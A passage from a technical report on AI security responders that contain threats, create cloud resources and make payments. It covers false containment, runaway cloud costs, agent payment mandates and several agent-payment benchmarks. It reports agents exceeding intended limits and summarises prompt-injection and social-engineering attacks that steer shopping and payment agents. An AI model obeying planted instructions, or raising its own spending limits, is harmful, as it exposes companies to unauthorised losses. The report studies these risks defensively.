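That is one false flag in roughly 100,000 harmless alerts. Microsoft could plausibly reach that rate by acting only on incidents where many signals agree, but a system can also achieve high precision by ignoring every attack that isn't obvious. The 99% figure doesn't show how many attacks Defender misses. Microsoft calculates it from its own production data, and no outside body appears to have checked it. The same is true of its older claim that disruption had prevented 91% of encryption attempts, reported in gHacks' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Automatic Attack Disruption promises an end of ransomware*.

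The new isolation feature covers only workstations, so it should not affect most of the Hyper-V servers where one action would cut off many systems. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation ends automatically after a set period, unless an analyst ends it sooner.

In Microsoft's example, a user at QNET, a direct-selling company, had opened a malicious file. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender classified the attack as active on one machine with no spread to others, and at 09:25:02 it selected isolation. The laptop was offline at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first detection, without any action by QNET's SOC.

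Those 128 seconds aren't comparable with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, because Microsoft counted from the first detection and CrowdStrike from the first access. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, though its list of attack techniques puts it at about 09:23. If the timeline is right, the attacker may have had up to 55 minutes, and faster isolation wouldn't shorten the part before detection.

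Customers can exempt particular users, addresses and groups of machines from attack disruption, although Microsoft advises against it. For groups, Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes one "semi" automation level at which all remediation actions require approval, but Microsoft's configuration guide states that attack disruption still runs without approval at the semi level. Only "no automated response" stops it, and that setting also turns off automated investigation for those machines. A company could therefore believe that its laptops were at "acts after approval" when they were at "acts and reports". A company has to open a support case to switch disruption off entirely.

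Analysts can release a machine or re-enable a user from the incident page or from a central record of actions, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains. In the small-business version, doing so requires the Security Administrator role. A company should make sure that at least one person with that role will still have a working account after a containment.

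CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, who built a test network with 18 users and simulated an attacker working through several accounts. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain. Enriquez was studying how attackers might trigger containment on purpose, but the result is also relevant to accidental containment, because nothing in Defender stopped it from disabling every account. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but pointed to its exclusions and customers' ability to reverse any action.

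The test is small and doesn't measure how often Defender is wrong, so it doesn't contradict the 99% figure. But it shows that high confidence in each detection doesn't limit the total damage. Trend Micro addresses part of this problem by exempting accounts with the Entra ID administrator role from its action for disabling users. The drawback is that an attacker who takes over such an account keeps it until a person intervenes.

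### Blackpoint's agent

Blackpoint Cyber, which runs security operations for IT service providers and their clients, released what it calls an AI SOC Agent for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in July 2026. The company's *The Clock Is Ticking* describes a machine-learning filter that separates likely threats from noise, and a confidence threshold for patterns such as suspicious logins and email rules. Above the threshold, the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts active sessions and records its reasoning. The company says this involves "no ticket, no approval queue". Below the threshold, the case goes to an analyst with the agent's reasoning.

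Despite the name, this leaves the agent less choice of action than Defender has. According to Blackpoint, the agent decides whether to act or pass the case on, and it takes the same steps whenever it acts. Defender selected isolation at QNET because the attack was on a single machine. Neither product weighs several actions against their harm to the business, as AgentSOC does, or writes its own commands. A fixed response makes the worst outcome for one account easy to predict, but the agent can't choose a milder step when the evidence is weak. Reversing its forced password reset is also more disruptive than lifting the suspension, because the user has to set up a new password.

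Blackpoint Cyber (2026) reports that it contains attacks in less than two minutes on average and in 21 seconds at best, but it does not publish a false containment rate with those figures. It also describes its training data inconsistently, citing nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches in a press release but millions of accounts and thousands of breaches in a blog post from the same day.

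Blackpoint sensibly began by running the model alongside its analysts until the model's recommendations consistently matched their judgement. The agent continues to retrain on analysts' decisions, which should help with doubtful cases, since analysts always see those. Retraining will correct confident mistakes only if analysts regularly review cases the agent has already handled.

### False containment in production

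Published cases of false containment in live systems, with a known cause and cost, are very hard to find, but false containment isn't necessarily rare. An analyst can release a wrongly isolated laptop in a few minutes, and neither the company nor the vendor has much reason to publicize the mistake.

The best-documented incident involves a correct containment. According to CSO Online's account of Enriquez's paper, a user entered a password on a phishing site in spring 2025. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, so they took the restrictions for signs of an attacker spreading through the network and started an emergency escalation that involved security leadership.

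Defender tags such incidents "Attack Disruption" and displays a yellow banner on them, but the analysts evidently didn't connect this with what they were seeing. An AI responder could make the same mistake. If it reads another product's containment as evidence that the attack is spreading, it may contain more machines, which then produce more of the same evidence.

### One mistake and the same mistake repeated

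Wrongly isolating one machine usually interrupts only one employee's work, but a single cause can lead to many wrong isolations. Suppose a company installs a new remote-support tool on all its laptops overnight, and the tool behaves like one that attackers use. Every laptop raises the same alert. A human analyst would probably notice the pattern after the first few, but a responder that investigates each alert separately, with the same model and the same kind of logs, may reach the same wrong conclusion thousands of times. Isolating another laptop only takes the same web request with a different identifier, so nothing slows the responder down unless other software limits how many machines it may isolate.

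An average precision of 99% doesn't rule out many wrongful isolations at one company at once. If a product isolates 10,000 machines a year across all its customers, 100 of those isolations would be wrong. They could be spread evenly, at about two a week and mostly at different companies, or they could all hit one company on one morning. The yearly average would be the same in both cases.

Recovery also gets harder with scale. If a responder wrongly isolates 5,000 laptops and 2% of them fail to reconnect, IT staff have to run a different script on each of those 100 laptops, many of which are in people's homes. Some of the IT staff's own laptops will be isolated too. Microsoft's staged release of detectors reduces the chance of such an error, and automatic expiry of the isolation limits how long the error lasts.

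### The 02:10 alert, if it was false

Suppose the person logged in at 02:10 is the finance employee, not a thief, and is finishing the month-end accounts in a hotel. The employee logged in over the hotel's network, which raised the alert, and then connected to the company VPN.

At about 02:12 the laptop goes offline. Email on the employee's phone also stops working, because it uses the disabled account. The employee rings the help desk, where staff have to verify the caller's identity because a thief who had just lost access might tell the same story. If the employee passes the check, an analyst re-enables the account, and it works again a few minutes later.

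An isolated laptop may stay offline after an analyst releases it, because it is still trying to send its traffic through the VPN and can't check in to receive the instruction. Disconnecting the VPN and restarting may fix this. If not, the employee needs the release script, but the isolated laptop can't download it and only an administrator can run it. An automatic expiry would solve the problem if the laptop could apply it without contacting the service. Otherwise, the employee can't work on the month-end accounts until they get to an office or borrow another computer. If the company has no night desk, their user account also stays disabled until morning.

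Ending the account's sessions and requiring a new login with a second factor, such as a code on the employee's phone, would have delayed the employee by about a minute. It would also have locked out the thief the responder suspected, because someone who has only a copied session token can't log in again. Isolating the laptop would not have stopped that thief, whose session runs on a different machine. Isolation would have been useful only if malware on the laptop had stolen the token, and the responder could have looked for evidence of that before cutting the employee off.

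## Creating and changing cloud resources

The responder at 02:10 also copied a disk to a new cloud machine and added server capacity. Neither change locks anyone out, so both look safer than isolating a laptop. But the company starts paying for them immediately, and employees won't report a problem with a server they don't know exists.

### Why a responder creates resources

One reason for a responder to create cloud resources is to preserve evidence. A single request can create a snapshot of a cloud disk, which is a copy of its contents at that moment. Investigators can attach the copy to a separate machine and search it while the original goes back into use. The snapshot doesn't include the server's memory, which may hold a stolen session token or some kinds of malware, so shutting the server down after copying the disk can still destroy evidence.

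A responder may also replace a compromised server with a clean one, since an attacker often leaves more than one way back in. This helps only if the stored image used to build the new server lacks the weakness that the attacker used. The responder should also have the replacement working before it touches the original. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the company's account of a major outage that October, describes software in its data warehouse service that automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. During the outage AWS couldn't supply new machines, so the replacements stalled halfway and the affected warehouses stopped answering queries. AWS staff finished restoring them almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

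Adding servers can keep a website running during a flood of traffic, but the company then pays to serve the attacker's requests. The attacker can probably send more requests for less than the company spends on servers to handle them. Filtering out the hostile traffic is usually cheaper if the responder can distinguish it from customer traffic.

The last reason is failover, which means moving a service to a copy in another region (a separate group of data centres). Someone must have set up the copy beforehand, and it may be out of date. In the October outage, customers who had copies of their database tables in other regions could keep using those copies, but they didn't fully catch up with the originals for more than two and a half hours. Switching to a copy that is behind can lose the latest orders, or leave staff with two versions of the data to reconcile.

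### One request, from credential to bill

To create a machine for examining the disk copy, the responder first needs a credential that proves its identity, typically a temporary one from a service that the cloud provider runs. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS now offers a verifiable identity for every agent and sub-agent, so that a company can tell them apart. AWS's credential service had errors during two periods of the October outage, and a responder that needed a new credential then might have been unable to do anything.

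The credential lets the responder act under a role, which is a list of permissions. A role might allow it to copy disks and start small machines in one region, or to start any machine in any region. The responder then sends a request to the provider's programming interface, stating the machine's type, the image to start it from, the network to put it in, and how many to start. Only that last number has to change to start two hundred machines instead of two.

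The provider checks that the role permits the request and that the new machine would fit within the account's quota, the maximum it may have running. If so, and if hardware is available, the machine starts. The provider does not check whether the company needs the machine, so that decision depends entirely on the responder's diagnosis.

The cloud provider's replies can mislead an agent. During the outage, requests for new servers failed with either "request limit exceeded" or "insufficient capacity". A responder might react to the first by trying again and to the second by requesting a larger or more expensive type of machine. Later that morning many requests succeeded, but the new machines had no working network connection for some time, so a responder has to test a machine before relying on it.

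Charges begin when the machine starts, and they reach the company's billing records hours later.

### Runaway cost

Take a responder that sees a service slow down under heavy traffic and adds machines. The traffic is an attack and keeps growing, so the responder adds more, until 200 are running. The attack stops, but nothing tells the responder to remove them. At an illustrative price of $30 an hour each, over a 72-hour holiday weekend, the bill is

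$$200 \text{ machines} \times 30 \text{ dollars per hour} \times 72 \text{ hours} = 432{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

A machine with several powerful graphics processors can cost $30 an hour, and the responder might choose one because the service under attack runs an AI model. With ordinary servers at 20 cents an hour, the same mistake would have cost $2,880. A limit based only on the number of machines would apply equally to both cases.

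The 200 machines cost $6,000 an hour, so it matters a lot how soon someone finds out. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the threshold before it sends any notice. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Azure budgets, cost data usually arrives in 8 to 24 hours, Azure compares it with the budget every 24 hours, and an email normally follows within an hour. If the data takes the full 24 hours and just misses a comparison, the email may arrive 49 hours after the money was spent. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says actual costs take about a day to appear, sometimes longer.

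| Type of budget | Delay | Cost of the 200 machines meanwhile | Does it stop the machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 8–12 hours between updates | $48,000–$72,000 | Only if the customer has set up an action that does so |
| Azure | Up to about 49 hours | Up to about $294,000 | No, but it can trigger the customer's own automation |
| Google Cloud, alerts only | Typically within a day | Up to about $144,000 | No, but the customer can automate a response |
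| Google Cloud, spend cap | Shorter, but not instant | Keeps rising | No |

These delays postpone the alert email, and someone still has to read it during a holiday weekend. AWS and Azure can also send alerts based on forecast costs. Those may come earlier when costs rise steadily, but a forecast can't include machines whose cost data hasn't arrived yet.

AWS customers can attach an action to a budget and have it run automatically or after approval. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, the action can apply a policy that restricts what an account may do, or target specific servers and databases. A policy against new resources would leave the 200 existing machines running and could stop the responder from starting the one machine it needs for the disk copy. Targeting specific servers helps little if the responder created them after an administrator set up the action.

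Google's spend cap pauses usage, but it currently covers only four services, two that run customers' code on demand and two that provide AI models. Virtual machines and storage keep running and accruing charges. A responder that runs on Google's Gemini model could therefore reach its cap during an incident and stop working while every server it had started stayed on. An administrator can lift the cap, but the service may take up to an hour to return to normal.

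AWS has a comparable limit for AI models. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that AWS's new Bedrock Gateway enforces a dollar budget before a request reaches a model. This controls what a company pays for the agent's reasoning, which may be much less than what it pays for the servers the agent rents.

Billing tools are therefore too slow to be the main protection against a mistake that costs $6,000 an hour. Bilal and colleagues propose giving an agent an execution budget, which limits what it may use in one run, and requiring it to roll back its changes. Hard quotas and short-lived credentials serve the same purpose because they take effect when the agent makes a request. An expiry time on each new machine would also help. If the 200 machines had shut down after four hours unless a person extended them, the bill would have been $24,000.

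### Exposed and ownerless resources

A disk copy contains everything on the original, including saved passwords, access keys and customer records. If the responder puts the copy on a network that the internet can reach, or shares it with an outside investigator by making it public, the responder causes a new data breach.

Replacement servers can be just as exposed. Companies usually configure a production server over months, restricting its network access, installing security software and sending its logs to the SOC. A server that a responder builds in two minutes has those protections only if they are part of the image or the account's default settings. Without the security software, the responder couldn't isolate the server later. If the replacement uses the old server's passwords, an attacker who copied them can also easily get back in.

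The danger lasts longer if nobody owns the new resource. An engineer who starts a server normally remembers it, or has colleagues who know whom to ask. But a server created by an AI responder keeps running after the responder's run has ended and the night analyst has gone home, and nobody installs its security updates. Staff may hesitate to delete a machine with a name like "forensic-copy-7" in case it is evidence in a legal dispute.

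Cloud providers record who made each request, so engineers can trace a resource afterwards. TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) describes an AWS agent that investigates changes in cost and traces them to the user or role behind them, but leaves the correction to engineers. The trace is useful only if each agent has its own role. If the responder shares a role with ten other programs, the record shows only that one of the eleven made the request. A responder can avoid most of this tracing by labelling each resource at creation with the incident number, a named human owner and a deletion date, and the company can refuse any creation request that lacks those labels.

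### Collisions with other automation

Other programs already change resources in a cloud account, and they can interfere with a responder. Many companies use autoscaling, which adds and removes servers as demand changes. If a responder isolates a server, autoscaling may treat it as failed because it has stopped answering, delete it along with the evidence, and start an identical one with the same weakness. Other companies keep the intended configuration in files and run software that regularly restores it. That software would remove a firewall rule the responder had just added, and the responder might then mistake the removal for the attacker's work.

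The October 2025 outage shows how such a collision can happen even without an AI agent. It began in DynamoDB, an AWS database service on which many customers and other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory that turns names into addresses. The right addresses change often, so AWS automates the updates. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. According to AWS, the failure went like this:

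1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted plans much older than its own, including the old plan that had just come into force.

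DynamoDB's directory entry was now empty. The deletion had also left the Enactors unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours.

Each Enactor changed an entry in a single transaction, which prevented a half-written mixture of two plans. But a complete plan could still replace a better one, because the Enactor didn't compare the plans' ages at the moment of writing. A responder has the same weakness if it reads a firewall's settings, investigates for 20 minutes and then writes its change. The usual remedy is to give every setting a version number and accept a change only if the number is still the one the responder read. This check can't detect that the responder's diagnosis has gone out of date if the firewall has stayed the same.

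The effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon, 14 and a half hours after the outage began. Once DynamoDB was back, the system that manages the servers AWS rents out tried to reconnect to a large number of physical machines at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually reduced incoming requests and restarted parts of the system.

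Health checks also started to fail on working equipment because new servers had joined before their network settings arrived. The automatic failover software then removed healthy capacity, and some applications lost connections until engineers switched the software off. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer (a system that distributes traffic among servers) can remove this way.

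The two Enactors interfered with each other even though they were copies of the same predictable program, from a company with long experience of automation. A language model's timing and choice of action are harder to predict, so its interactions with other software are harder to test beforehand. The outage didn't involve AI, however, so it can't be used to estimate how often an AI responder would interfere with other software.

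A responder active that night could have made matters worse. Many customers first saw a sudden wave of failed connections, which a responder might have mistaken for an attack. If it had then started replacement servers and repeated every failed request, it would have added to the load that AWS engineers were trying to reduce. Some customers also couldn't sign in to AWS's management console for about an hour and a half, so staff who relied on the console to stop the responder might have been unable to.

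### Agents that open their own accounts

So far the responder has worked inside an account the company already had. On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, announced an arrangement with the payments company Stripe that lets an AI agent open a new Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a domain and receive an API token, the key it needs to deploy software. Cloudflare and Stripe designed this for coding agents working at a user's request, but a responder with the same tool could, for example, put up a status page on a new domain while its company's website is down.

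The agent first looks up services in a catalogue. Stripe then confirms the identity of the logged-in user, and Cloudflare opens an account for that user and returns a token. For payment, Stripe sends Cloudflare a separate payment token that stands in for the user's card, so the agent never sees the card number.

The user must accept Cloudflare's terms of service. If the user's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the user must also grant access to it through OAuth, the standard way to let one application access an account with another. If no payment method is on file, the agent asks the user to add one. Cloudflare says no other human step is required.

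A person can complete these steps long before the agent buys anything. Stripe advises users who want to avoid browser pop-ups to log in, link their accounts and add a payment method before they start the agent. The link stays valid until somebody removes it. Stripe's command-line tool, which the agent also uses, has one option that accepts a provider's terms without prompting and another that confirms requests automatically. If both are on, the user may never see the terms that Cloudflare says a human must accept.

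Cloudflare says the default spending limit is $100 a month for any one provider, while Kernel, another provider in the scheme, says it is often $50. Stripe enforces the limit separately for each provider, so an agent that uses three providers can spend $300 a month at the $100 limit. The catalogue now has more than 60 providers, which at $100 each would allow over $6,000 a month.

Even so, this spending limit is a far tighter control than the cloud budgets above. The 200 machines would have used up $100 in one minute. The limit can also take effect before any money is spent. Prisma, a database provider, rejects an upgrade whose cost would exceed the limit, and counts extra usage charges towards the same limit.

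Unless the company blocks the agent from using the command that changes the limit, the agent may be able to raise it. The command is in the same tool that the agent runs, and a user can skip its prompts by including the new amount. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna writes that agents also work in a development environment by default, so they can't affect live systems. But Stripe's tool also has a command for switching to a different environment.

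A new account also makes the ownership problem more serious. If the responder uses an employee's Stripe login and that employee has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare opens one under the employee's email address. The company's cloud quotas, budget actions and logs don't cover that account. Whoever cleans up after the incident has to know that it exists. Removing a service doesn't delete the credentials that Stripe's tool has already written to the user's computer.

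## Payments and other transactions

An AI responder can stop or start transactions. It may hold a transfer, such as a supplier payment queued for the morning, or freeze a card or crypto wallet. It may also pay for emergency capacity, a specialist incident-response firm or a substitute for a service that is down.

### Stopping money and spending it

Stopping a payment can do harm even though the money stays with the company. Suppose an $80,000 payment is for components that the supplier ships only once the money arrives. If the alert was false and nobody releases the payment before the bank's cut-off time, the goods leave at least a day late and a production line may stand idle. Freezing a company card can do wider damage, since it stops every subscription on that card, possibly including the service that runs the responder.

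The responder has more time here than it had with the laptop, because the money won't leave before morning. It can alert the finance department, whose staff can ring the supplier before the cut-off. Although an isolated laptop can sensibly reconnect by itself after a set period, a hold on a payment shouldn't expire automatically, because the money may go straight to the thief. A named person should decide whether to release the payment, early enough to meet the cut-off.

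If a responder hires outside help because of a wrong diagnosis, the company pays for help it doesn't need and may be tied to a minimum contract term. Even if the diagnosis is right, the responder may pay the attacker. An attacker who controls the finance employee's mailbox may have altered the invoices in it, and the responder may look there for a specialist firm's bank details.

### How an agent gets authority to pay

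The crudest way to let an agent make payments is to give it a card number or a bank login. The agent can then spend whatever the card or account allows, and so can anyone who steals its credentials. A spending mandate is narrower. It records an agent's limited authority to spend, stating the amount, payee, purpose and expiry. Other companies in the payment chain can check a purchase against the mandate before any money moves.

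Google announced a format for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It released the current version, 0.2, in April 2026, adding support for purchases with no person present. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, which is now developing standards from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

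AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each has an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which authorises a particular purchase. The table combines the limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* with the checkout limits in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

| Limit | AP2 field | How it works |
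|---|---|---|
| Amount of one payment | Amount range | Sets a maximum and, optionally, a minimum in one currency |
| Total amount | Budget | The verifier adds up all payments under the same mandate |
| Payee | Allowed payees | Lists the merchants the agent may pay |
| Purpose | Line items | Lists acceptable products and quantities |
| Source of the money | Allowed payment instruments | Lists the cards or accounts the agent may use |
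| Frequency | Agent recurrence | Sets an interval, such as monthly, and optionally a maximum number of payments |
| Time | Execution date and expiry | Set when the payment may happen and when the mandate lapses |
| Link to the order | Reference and transaction ID | Tie the payment to a digital fingerprint of the order |

In AP2's example, the open mandates allow the agent to buy one pair of sneakers from one merchant for up to $200, and they expire after an hour. Thirteen seconds after the user authorises them, the agent signs a closed mandate to pay $199.

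Many of these limits are optional, and omitting them can be expensive. If a mandate sets a $200 maximum per payment and an "on demand" frequency, but no budget, maximum count or expiry, the agent can spend $200 any number of times.

The units are also easy to get wrong. The amount-range field takes whole cents, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget field's definition doesn't state a unit, and its example is 1000.00. If a company writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and the verifier reads the number as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000.

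### A purchase with no person present

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out how an agent buys something after the user has left:

1. The user approves the open mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
2. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting order.
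3. The agent selects open mandates that cover the order, writes the closed ones and signs them with its own key.
4. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this purchase.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandates and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks the token, and both return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires each party to run its checks in deterministic code, even if it uses a language model for everything else. A merchant or credential provider that can't determine whether a purchase meets the limits can ask the user to come back and approve it, which at 02:10 probably means the purchase waits until morning.

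AP2's mandates suit shopping better than incident response. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, which is easy to choose when buying concert tickets. A company can't know when its next incident will happen, so a mandate for emergency help has to be valid at all times. The company could renew the mandate daily and limit it in other ways, for example to one incident-response firm, one fixed package and a single use.

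### Card networks and stablecoins

The card networks have their own schemes for payments by AI agents. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* reports that Visa requires companies offering agentic payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Rai's (2026) *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants verify who an agent is and what it may do. American Express's promise to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, reported in The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*, is the only one of these measures that settles who pays for an agent's mistake.

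Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep them worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Agents can spend them through x402, a protocol for paying for individual web requests. The seller's server answers a request with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment. The simplest limit on losses is the wallet's balance, since an agent with $50 can't lose more than that unless it can also refill the wallet.

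### Which payments the company can reverse

The kind of payment largely determines whether a mistake is recoverable. The table uses US rules for bank transfers.

| Payment | Can the company get the money back? |
|---|---|
| Card | Often. It can dispute the charge for weeks or months, and the merchant may have to return the money. |
| Ordinary bank transfer (ACH) | Sometimes. It has five banking days to reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong payee, but the money may already be gone. |
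| Wire transfer | Rarely. Once a bank has accepted the order, cancelling it generally requires that bank's agreement. |
| Instant payment | Only if the payee returns it. The payment is final within seconds. |
| Stablecoin | Generally only if the payee sends it back. Some issuers can freeze tokens, but freezing doesn't return them. |

When a payment is final, nobody can repair the loss afterwards, which strengthens the case for letting a responder put payments on hold unsupervised but weakens the case for letting it spend unsupervised. A company that wants its responder to buy emergency services could restrict it to a card with a low limit. AP2 would suit that arrangement, since its documentation describes support for cards first and lists real-time bank transfers as a later addition. It also provides a sample for x402.

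### Tests of agents that buy

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks each. The agents bought financial data from simulated sellers and paid in real stablecoins, within a small budget. Some sellers set traps, such as charging more than the listed price or asking the agent to pay again for data it had already bought. Software compared each payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report.

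Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once, and 175 of the 960 runs failed. Agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for a second payment, and they accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the listed price. Overspending was a smaller problem. Agents succeeded on 94% of the tasks that tested whether they could work within a tight budget.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests for a second payment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine, although it had passed every budget task. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that stays within its budget will also notice cheating.

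The model that passes a task isn't always the one that spends the least. In one task, Opus refused to pay a seller another $0.001 for the same document and bought it elsewhere for $0.010. It passed after spending $0.022 in total, while Sonnet paid the extra charge and failed after spending $0.013. Refusing the extra charge is probably better when the invoice is for $80,000, but the benchmark tested only tiny sums, with one run per model and task. Chen and colleagues work for the company that runs the gateway they used to test the models.

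*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested whether people could talk an agent into paying the wrong recipient. The study collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest with a simulated bank and a $6,500 prize pool, then replayed them against 14 models. In half of the set-ups, a policy check between the model and the payment tool accepted or refused each action the model proposed. The check was ordinary deterministic software.

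At the three levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models without the policy check sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials, or about 0.2%. With the check, they never did so in 69,297 trials. The check still let 25,370 payments through, so it wasn't blocking everything. Uchibeke's company makes the check. The attacks were also far from independent, since two of the 790 contest sessions at these levels produced half of the forbidden transfers.

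At the strictest of the three levels, 79% of attacks on the models alone led to a payment request, usually to the one approved recipient. Uchibeke doesn't judge whether those payments were legitimate. A list of approved payees stops an agent from paying a stranger, but not from paying an approved supplier for something the company doesn't need.

Approved suppliers can cheat too. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes a genuine seller that passes every identity check and delivers a real service, but charges 30% above its own list price. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), all 18 models running a simulated business paid part of their purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers. Defective goods accounted for 53% of that money. No check at the moment of payment would have detected them, although paying in stages might have limited the loss. The test's rankings are unreliable because,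 for 15 of the models, the variation between runs in the share of budget lost was larger than the average share lost.

Signed mandates don't prevent an agent from being deceived. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials; it never did so without the instruction. The mandates remained valid throughout. The test was small and used an older model, and the user was present to approve the purchase.

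When no person is present, nobody sees the final order before the agent signs it. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed version 0.2 and listed 48 threats, rating eight of them high. They found no complete public deployment, so they demonstrated attacks on a system they built themselves. One threat needs no attacker at the time of purchase. If the user leaves a limit blank, the agent may set one that is too generous before the user signs.

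None of these tests put a security responder in the middle of an incident, with a service down and an attacker perhaps reading its sources.

### Knight Capital

The US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. The incident is the standard precedent for fast, faulty automated transactions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described what happened in an October 2013 order.

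When Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, a technician missed one. The new software reused an old setting, which on the missed server still activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop once it had completed a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the count of completed trades. From 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

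Knight's systems had produced 97 emails pointing to the fault before the market opened. Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The old function then started running on those servers as well.

Knight had set a $2 million cap on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under Rule 15c3-5.

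That rule, which dates from 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders automatically before sending them. Most of its requirements have a plain equivalent for an agent that pays:

| Rule 15c3-5 | Equivalent for a paying agent |
|---|---|
| Block orders that exceed a total credit or capital threshold | One ceiling on spending across all payees, cards and agents |
| Reject orders outside set price or size limits, singly or over a short period | A maximum per payment and per hour, and a comparison with the contract price |
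| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | A comparison with earlier payments and receipts |
| Allow only authorised people to use the trading system | A separate identity and permission for each agent |
| Keep the controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control | Limits that neither the agent nor its vendor can change |
| Send reports of completed trades to supervisors immediately | An immediate notice of each payment to the finance department |

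The checks for price and duplicates cover the most common errors in Agent Money Benchmark, where duplicate payments and payments above the listed price were the main fault in 110 of the 175 failed runs. The ceiling on total spending is easier to overlook. Stripe's limit applies to each provider separately and does not cap the total. Dakota, a payments provider, avoids this by refusing to add a payee to any of its mandates that lacks an overall ceiling.

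The price check is the hardest to apply here. A broker can compare an order with the current market price, but there is no public price for a forensic team hired overnight, so the company would have to agree rates with a few firms beforehand. Knight could also sell the shares it had bought by mistake and recover most of their value, but a company whose agent sends a stablecoin payment to a thief has no asset to resell.

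### Who bears a wrong payment

An agent's purchase can bind the company even if nobody at the company knew about it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract without any person reviewing it. A supplier may also be able to enforce the deal if the company's own conduct made the agent appear authorised. An internal rule forbidding purchases by the agent may not help if the supplier couldn't have known about it. The company has a better defence if the supplier can read the agent's mandate.

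Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code is the main source of law for commercial bank payments in the United States. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a digital key. According to Mondaq, if the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if the customer didn't authorise it. An exception covers outsiders who got in without help from the customer's staff, systems or information, but it is unlikely to cover a payment that the customer's own responder sent with a valid key.

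Consumers have more protection, though it may not cover overspending by their own agents. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* gives typical limits on a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments of $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards. But if a consumer gives an agent their credentials, US law on electronic transfers presumes that the agent's payments are authorised, even those beyond what the consumer intended. Credit cards leave more room for disputes over goods that never arrive or aren't as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss.

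In Britain, customer authentication rules require the payer to know the amount and the payee, which is hard to meet if an agent chooses both later. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that an exemption for merchants the customer has already approved may cover some cases.

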